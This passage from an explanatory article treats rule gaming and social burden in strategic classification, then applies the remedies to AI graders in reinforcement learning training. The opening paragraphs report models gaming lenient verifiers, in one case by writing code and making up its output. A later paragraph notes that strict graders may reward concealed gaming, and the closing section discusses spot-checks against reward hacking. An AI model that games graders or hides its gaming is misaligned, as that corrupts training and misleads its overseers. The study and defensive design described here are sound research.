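Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but still worked through most sums correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect verifier.

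Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how good the answers with the rewarded feature usually are. Rewarding the feature stalls progress if those answers are already better than average, and can make the model lose its ability to do the task if they are worse than average and fairly common. A low initial error rate does not make a verifier safe. One that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

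If a strict verifier rejects every answer to a class of problems, the model cannot learn that class. The models that had to avoid English could adapt because they sometimes produced another form of answer that earned a reward. A model cannot adapt this way if its solutions never contain the function name that a software test expects. Even random rejections may do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi report that the OLMo model finished at a lower level when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random.

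Lenient graders also don't always cause the failures that Egashira and colleagues produced. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that were too weak to catch some bugs, without adding any errors. In three families of models, the share of wrong solutions that passed the tests did not grow during training, and in one family such solutions appeared to decline. Nearly half of the undeserved reward in one run still went to programs with real bugs, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on separate problems hardly changed.

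Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. A weak model may never produce the feature that a lenient grader wrongly rewards, so a loophole can become more dangerous as a model becomes more capable. Strict graders may also reward skill at concealing gaming, because they reward gaming only when they fail to detect it.

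Models also differ in how well they withstand errors, for reasons that may have little to do with strength. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly larger model, collapsed when they reversed 30%. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so Qwen's tolerance for wrongful rejections may be part of the reason they appear harmless.

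## How can a rule resist gaming at less cost to the honest?

An institution that has to make its rule harder to game can reduce the burden on honest agents. It can choose a rule that requires less of them, limit what agents know about the rule, make features harder to fake, check some claims and punish those who fake them, or review its rejections afterwards. It can also set the threshold somewhat below the most accurate one, or pay part of a disadvantaged group's costs without raising the threshold.

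The table compares the remedies that need more explanation. For people, the evidence is proofs and simulated behaviour, but for AI graders, researchers have tried some of the remedies in real training runs and evaluations.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost to the institution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count social burden in training | The weights in the rule | Little accuracy, if burden gets a mild weight | Real credit data, simulated responses |
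| Announce several possible rules | What agents know | Less openness about its decisions | Made-up data and census data, simulated responses |
| Give costly rejections more weight | Who passes without changing anything | Little accuracy, if the extra weight is mild | Real data, but nobody games |
| Make features harder to fake | The cost of gaming | The price of the change | A small simulation for people, experiments with AI agents |
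| Check claims and penalise fakes | What gaming earns on average | Inspections and false accusations | Proofs and simulations |
| Recheck rejected outputs | The first grader's errors | A second grader | Training experiments with AI systems |

### Counting the burden in training

An institution can include the burden in the quantity it minimises when it trains a rule. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, look for the scoring function *f* that minimises

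∑<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(Δ<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, *f*) + *λR*(*f*)

An agent passes with a score of at least 0. Δ<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) stands for the features that agent *i* presents after responding to *f*, and *L* is 1 if the institution then makes the wrong decision and 0 if it makes the right one. The other term adds up the social burden over the deserving agents in the training data:

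*R*(*f*) = ∑<sub>*i*: *y*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1</sub> min *c*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*′), with the minimum over all *x*′ such that *f*(*x*′) ≥ 0

The number *λ* sets how much a unit of burden counts compared with one error. If *λ* is 0, the institution trains for accuracy alone.

Training is difficult because agents' responses to the rule jump. An agent just within reach of a pass moves all the way to the boundary, while one just out of reach doesn't move, so small adjustments to the rule often don't show whether they help. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the jump with a smooth approximation during training.

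The extra term is most useful when several rules are equally accurate. Suppose a university sees a coursework mark and a test score. Deserving applicants all have 1.2 for coursework and 0.4 on the test, undeserving applicants have 0 on both, and raising either by 1 costs as much as a place is worth. The university could require 1.1 for coursework or 1.1 on the test. Either rule admits only the deserving applicants, because an undeserving applicant would have to spend more than a place is worth to pass. But deserving applicants pass the coursework rule without spending anything, and have to spend 0.7 of a place's value to pass the test rule. Training for accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either rule, while any positive *λ* favours coursework. With only one score, the university can't choose between scores in this way, and the extra term can only lower the threshold.

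Levanon and Rosenfeld tried the method on records of credit card spending that show whether each customer defaulted. They trained rules with different values of *λ* and plotted accuracy against burden. A small *λ* reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. They got similar results when the extra term instead measured agents' average gain, or how many rejected people could reverse the decision at a reasonable cost.

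The experiment simulated customers' responses from an assumed cost function, so it shows that less burdensome rules exist if the assumption is right. It doesn't show that real borrowers would save anything. In a separate test on made-up data, an institution that assumed changes cost four times as much as they did made 74% of its decisions correctly. Preparing for the worst case within a range of possible costs raised this to 91%. However, an institution that prepares for very low gaming costs will usually set a higher bar, and this test did not measure the resulting burden. An institution could instead measure the costs, as Björkegren and colleagues did by paying people in Nairobi to game their app.

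### Leaving part of the rule open

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the institution publishes a set of possible rules and privately picks one. It may leave open the threshold, which of several complete rules it will use, or the exact weight of each feature within a published range. The agents are cautious and change their features only if they would then pass under every rule in the set.

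The paper's example is a firm whose coding interview will cover either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms. Suppose the job is worth 1 and preparing for either topic costs 0.6. A candidate who knows neither topic would prepare if the firm announced the topic, but wouldn't prepare for both, because that costs 1.2. A candidate who knows both needs no preparation. A qualified candidate who is rusty on one topic has to spend 0.6 to be sure of passing, and wastes it if the interview covers the other topic.

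Under this kind of ambiguity, social burden is the average minimum cost for deserving agents to satisfy every rule in the set, so adding rules to a set can never lower it. But an institution that can discourage gaming with ambiguity can also apply a more lenient rule. In one test on made-up data, a rule trained as if nobody gamed was 62.9% accurate once agents responded. A single published rule that anticipated gaming reached 88.4% but imposed a very high burden, because all its errors were rejections of deserving agents. With three possible rules, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the burden was very low. The institution actually applied the rule trained as if nobody gamed, and the other two only discouraged undeserving agents from trying to pass.

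More ambiguity does not always lower the burden. In another simulation, it fell at first and then rose moderately as the number of possible rules grew. Making only the threshold ambiguous has a limited effect, because it works like an increase in the cost of gaming.

In a test that predicted employment from Alabama census records, the institution disclosed only a range for each of the rule's weights. Accuracy rose as the permitted ranges widened, then levelled off once the institution no longer used all the ambiguity it was allowed. When a rule was trained as fully public and its weights were blurred afterwards, accuracy soon fell to about 50%, the same as random guessing. An institution therefore has to choose the rule and the ambiguity together.

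Among all the rules trained on the census data, the burden was highest at middling accuracy and consistently lower for accurate rules. Inaccurate rules had a fairly low average burden, but they fell into two clusters, and some had very high burdens. Rules of similar accuracy also differed widely in burden, though less so when accuracy was high.

This pattern is compatible with the theorem of Milli and colleagues, in which greater accuracy always comes with a greater burden. The theorem assumes that the cost of a change depends only on how likely the agent looks to be deserving before and after it. In the census test, the cost depends on how far each feature moves, so two equally accurate rules can require very different effort, as the coursework rule and the test rule do. The theorem also covers thresholds only up to the most accurate one, which excludes needlessly strict rules.

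A trade-off between accuracy and burden remains even when agents have many features. Once an institution has found the least burdensome rule at each level of accuracy, choosing a more accurate rule means accepting at least as much burden. The credit card results suggest that training for accuracy alone often produces rules that are more burdensome than their accuracy requires, so the burden could be reduced with little loss of accuracy.

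The ambiguity results depend on simulated agents who never gamble. A real candidate might take the risk of preparing for only one topic. A candidate with a friend at the firm might also find out which topic it has chosen and gain an advantage over equally qualified candidates.

### Reducing the heaviest burden

Lowering the average burden may not help the group that bears the most. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* proposes a training method, MISOB, meant to reduce that group's burden. The paper studies recourse, the changes that would reverse a rejection, and does not model gaming. A deserving person's burden is the cost of the change an algorithm recommends after a rejection, or zero if the person passes.

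The institution trains a rule in the usual way and calculates each person's burden *b*<sub>*i*</sub>. It then trains again, giving each of the *N* people in the data the weight

1 + *aN* × *b*<sub>*i*</sub> / ∑<sub>*j*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub>

and repeats these steps several times. With 1,000 people and *a* = 0.3, someone who bears 1% of the total burden gets a weight of 4, so a wrong decision about that person counts four times as much as one about someone with no burden. The institution doesn't need to know anyone's race or gender during training.

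The main experiment used census data on American adults, with *a* = 0.3, three ways of recommending changes and three ways of dividing people into groups. MISOB lowered the worst-off group's burden in all nine combinations without reducing accuracy. In one comparison by race, that burden fell from 4.56 to 3.01 and accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. Every group's burden fell, but an institution that looked only at the gap between the most and least burdened groups would have rejected the change, because the gap widened from 0.03 to 0.85. It widened because the least burdened group's burden fell further, from about 4.5 to about 2.2.

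Equalising the groups' pass rates among qualified people did much worse, raising the heaviest burden in eight of the nine combinations.

MISOB seems unlikely to do as well against gaming. In the comparison by race, the original rule recognised only 27% of qualified people in the worst-served group, and MISOB raised this to 52%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from relaxing a rule that was too strict even for people who never game. If undeserving people could alter their features, a more lenient rule might let many of them in. Accuracy can also fall when *a* is above 0.5.

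### Making features harder to fake

An institution can sometimes change what gaming costs. For example, a bank that counts credit cards when assessing borrowers may also issue cards, so its fees and eligibility rules affect how easily people can get more. Levanon and Rosenfeld let the institution choose both the rule and the cost function, with a penalty for changing the cost function. On synthetic data with two features, accuracy was 72% when costs were fixed and 97% when the institution could adjust them.

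Making gaming more costly can help honest agents because the institution can then set a lower threshold. In the opening admissions example, the university needs a threshold of 0.7, and two in five deserving applicants have to inflate their scores. If inflation cost ten times as much, nobody would inflate by more than 0.02, so the university could set the threshold at 0.52. Only one deserving applicant in 25 would then have to inflate, and the social burden would fall from 0.2 to 0.02.

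The benefit is less clear when a score indicates only how likely someone is to deserve to pass. In the worked example with likelihoods, the same tenfold increase lowers deserving agents' average spending from 0.113 to 0.010, but social burden rises from 0.57 to 2.34. The added burden comes from costs that no agent would choose to pay. An institution that judged this remedy by social burden alone would reject it, even though deserving agents spend far less and the same share of them, a quarter, fail.

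### Checks with penalties

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* calculates how many checks are worthwhile when inspectors sometimes accuse honest applicants.

Suppose half the applicants are qualified and meet the threshold honestly. The rest can reach it by faking. Passing is worth 1, and faking lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.3. A check always exposes a fake, and anyone who fails one loses the place and receives a penalty worth 3, for a total loss of 4. If the institution checks a share *p* of applicants, a faker gains 1 − 0.3 − 4*p* on average. This is zero when *p* is 0.175, so checking 17.5% of applicants is just enough to deter everyone from faking.

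The institution also falsely flags honest applicants, at 0.3 times the checking rate *p*, and those flagged lose 4 as well. A qualified applicant therefore gains 1 − 1.2*p* on average and stays away once *p* exceeds about 0.83.

| Checking rate | Unqualified applicants | Qualified applicants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All fake and pass | All pass | 50% |
| 10% | All fake, and one in ten fails a check | 3% fail because of false flags | 53.5% |
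| 17.5% | None fake | 5.25% fail because of false flags | 97.4% |
| 50% | None fake | 15% fail because of false flags | 92.5% |
| 80% | None fake | 24% fail because of false flags | 88% |
| 85% | None fake | None apply | 50% |

Checking more than 17.5% of applicants deters no one else and only adds false accusations. With 1,000 applicants, an institution that checks 50% instead of 17.5% wrongly accuses about 75 qualified people instead of about 26.

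Checking too little is the greater danger, however. At a checking rate of 17%, every unqualified applicant still fakes and accuracy is only 56%, whereas at 20% accuracy is 97%. An institution that is unsure what faking costs should therefore check slightly more than its best estimate suggests. Accuracy drops so steeply because all the unqualified applicants in the example are alike.

When applicants differ in what they would lose if caught, some gaming may be worth tolerating. Suppose one unqualified applicant in 20 would lose only 2. Deterring this group too would require a checking rate of 35%. Accuracy would fall from 95.3% to 94.8%, because the extra false flags would outnumber the fakes prevented. The paper proves a similar result for inspections that cost money. Remaining gaming therefore does not by itself show that the checks have failed.

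Checks can burden honest applicants less than a higher threshold does. Suppose passing is worth 1, qualified applicants start with a score of 1 and unqualified ones with 0, and each point of faking costs 0.3. Without checks, the institution could raise its threshold from 1 to 3.33. Unqualified applicants would have to spend as much as passing is worth, so they would give up, and every qualified applicant would pass after spending 0.7. With a threshold of 1 and a checking rate of 17.5%, qualified applicants lose only 0.21 on average. But the higher threshold sorts applicants without error and requires no inspectors, so an institution interested only in its own results would choose it.

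The institution can't raise the threshold in this way if qualified applicants already reach the maximum score. It could remove the incentive to fake scores by admitting at most 30% of top scorers, chosen at random, but it would then turn away at least 70% of qualified applicants. Checks are most valuable when a score is informative and easy to fake, and qualified applicants already reach the maximum.

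Inspections are harder to plan when applicants can fake more than one thing. If faking either income or assets would earn 0.7 before any checks, checking 17.5% of income claims and 10% of asset claims just leads everyone to fake their assets. Finding the best way to divide a fixed number of inspections among many kinds of claim is computationally intractable in general. The problem becomes tractable if the institution can buy as many inspections as it wants at a set price and counts only the gaming it deters.

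### Why firms prefer harsher penalties

Applicants in the model respond only to the checking rate multiplied by the loss when caught. Any combination with a product of 0.7 deters faking, so the firm can check many people and punish mildly, or check few and punish harshly. Suppose checks cost the firm 0.03 times the checking rate, and each wrongly accused person suffers harm equal to 0.3 times the square of the loss, so doubling the loss quadruples the harm. The firm's value below is accuracy minus the cost of checks, and social value also subtracts the harm to the wrongly accused.

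| Loss when caught | Checking rate | Qualified applicants falsely flagged | Firm's value | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| 2 | 35% | 10.5% | 0.937 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 5.25% | 0.969 | 0.843 |
| 7 | 10% | 3% | 0.982 | 0.762 |

A firm prefers the bottom row, because fewer checks cost less and wrongly reject fewer qualified people. It has no reason to limit the penalty unless the law requires it, since the wrongly accused bear the harm. A social planner, who counts that harm, would choose a loss of 2, with twice as many checks as the example with a loss of 4. This choice depends on harm growing faster than the loss, because the average loss to a qualified applicant is 0.21 in every row, though in the bottom row it falls entirely on 3% of them.

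If faking becomes more tempting, the planner should check more often but keep the penalty the same. For example, if faking cost 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best penalty would still be a loss of 2, but the checking rate would rise from 35% to 45%.

When the firm doesn't set the penalty, it may check more than is best for society, rather than less. In the paper's simulation of 12,000 varied applicants, the best checking rate was 80% for the firm and 75% for society. The firm still ignored the harm of false accusations, but it could no longer replace checks with harsher penalties.

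These results come from proofs and simulations, and the model leaves out both appeals and the burden of complying with a check that one passes. The food assistance study by Homonoff and Somerville suggests that this burden can be serious, because eligible households lost benefits when they had less time to reschedule an interview. A real system of checks would therefore burden honest people by more than the average loss of 0.21.

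### Which remedies carry over to AI graders?

Rechecking rejected answers is one of the better-tested remedies for AI graders. Xu and colleagues' TinyV and Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier both do this, and both improved training results. Cai and colleagues' corrections instead reduce the harm of wrong verdicts without changing them. Whether rechecking works depends on how well the second grader resists gaming. In the earlier example, the hardened grader rejects 482 of 1,000 outputs, including 90 correct ones. Suppose a second grader accepts 80% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Total errors then fall from 98 to 34. If it accepts 20% of the wrong ones, rechecking undoes the hardening and total errors rise to 104.

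In the same example, 12% of passes and about 4% of rejections are mistakes before hardening. After hardening, fewer than 2% of passes are mistakes, but nearly 20% of rejections are. A laboratory should therefore have its reviewers focus on rejections if its grader is strict and on passes if it is lenient.

Making gaming harder also carries over well, as Thaman's restrictions on the environment showed. But legitimate scores fell when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, so a laboratory should check whether honest agents use something before taking it away.

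The nearest test of checks with penalties is in *Countdown-Code*, where penalising a system whenever the researchers caught it gaming preserved its legitimate performance. Spot-checking only some passes is an extension of that idea. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and failing a check earns −3, so getting caught again costs 4. Suppose also that gaming takes no effort and works unless the laboratory checks the output, and that false flags occur at the same rate as before. An AI system doesn't have the option of staying away, so gaming has to earn less than an honest attempt. If *s* is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, the laboratory has to check at least this share of passes:

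(1 − *s*) / (4 × (1 − 0.3*s*))

This comes to about 3% for problems the system solves 90% of the time and 23% for those it solves 10% of the time. Spot-checking all problems at the same rate would waste effort on easy ones and could leave gaming worthwhile on hard ones.

A laboratory also has more reason than a lender to avoid rare checks with harsh penalties. A borrower can read about a penalty and stay honest, but a system in training learns from the rewards it receives. If the laboratory checks 1% of passes, it has a 92% chance of checking none of eight gamed attempts at a problem, and training will then reinforce the gaming. If it checks 17.5%, that chance falls to 21%. Checking suspicious passes first would catch more gaming with the same number of reviews, but if reviewers find unusual solutions suspicious, most false flags will fall on correct but unconventional work.

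Training an AI grader to account for burden would need a different measure, because the minimum cost of passing is a poor guide to the harm of a wrongful rejection. A laboratory could collect correct outputs in rare forms and give extra weight to any that its AI judge rejects, much as MISOB gives extra weight to people with heavy burdens. This proposal would require the laboratory to verify independently that those outputs are correct.

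Announcing several possible rules looks least promising. A system that must guess the name `get_annotation` already faces an ambiguous rule. In training, a system would also learn from its rewards which grader the laboratory actually uses, whatever the laboratory announced. The laboratory could switch between graders at random, but a correct solution in an unusual form would then be guaranteed a reward only if it satisfied all of them.
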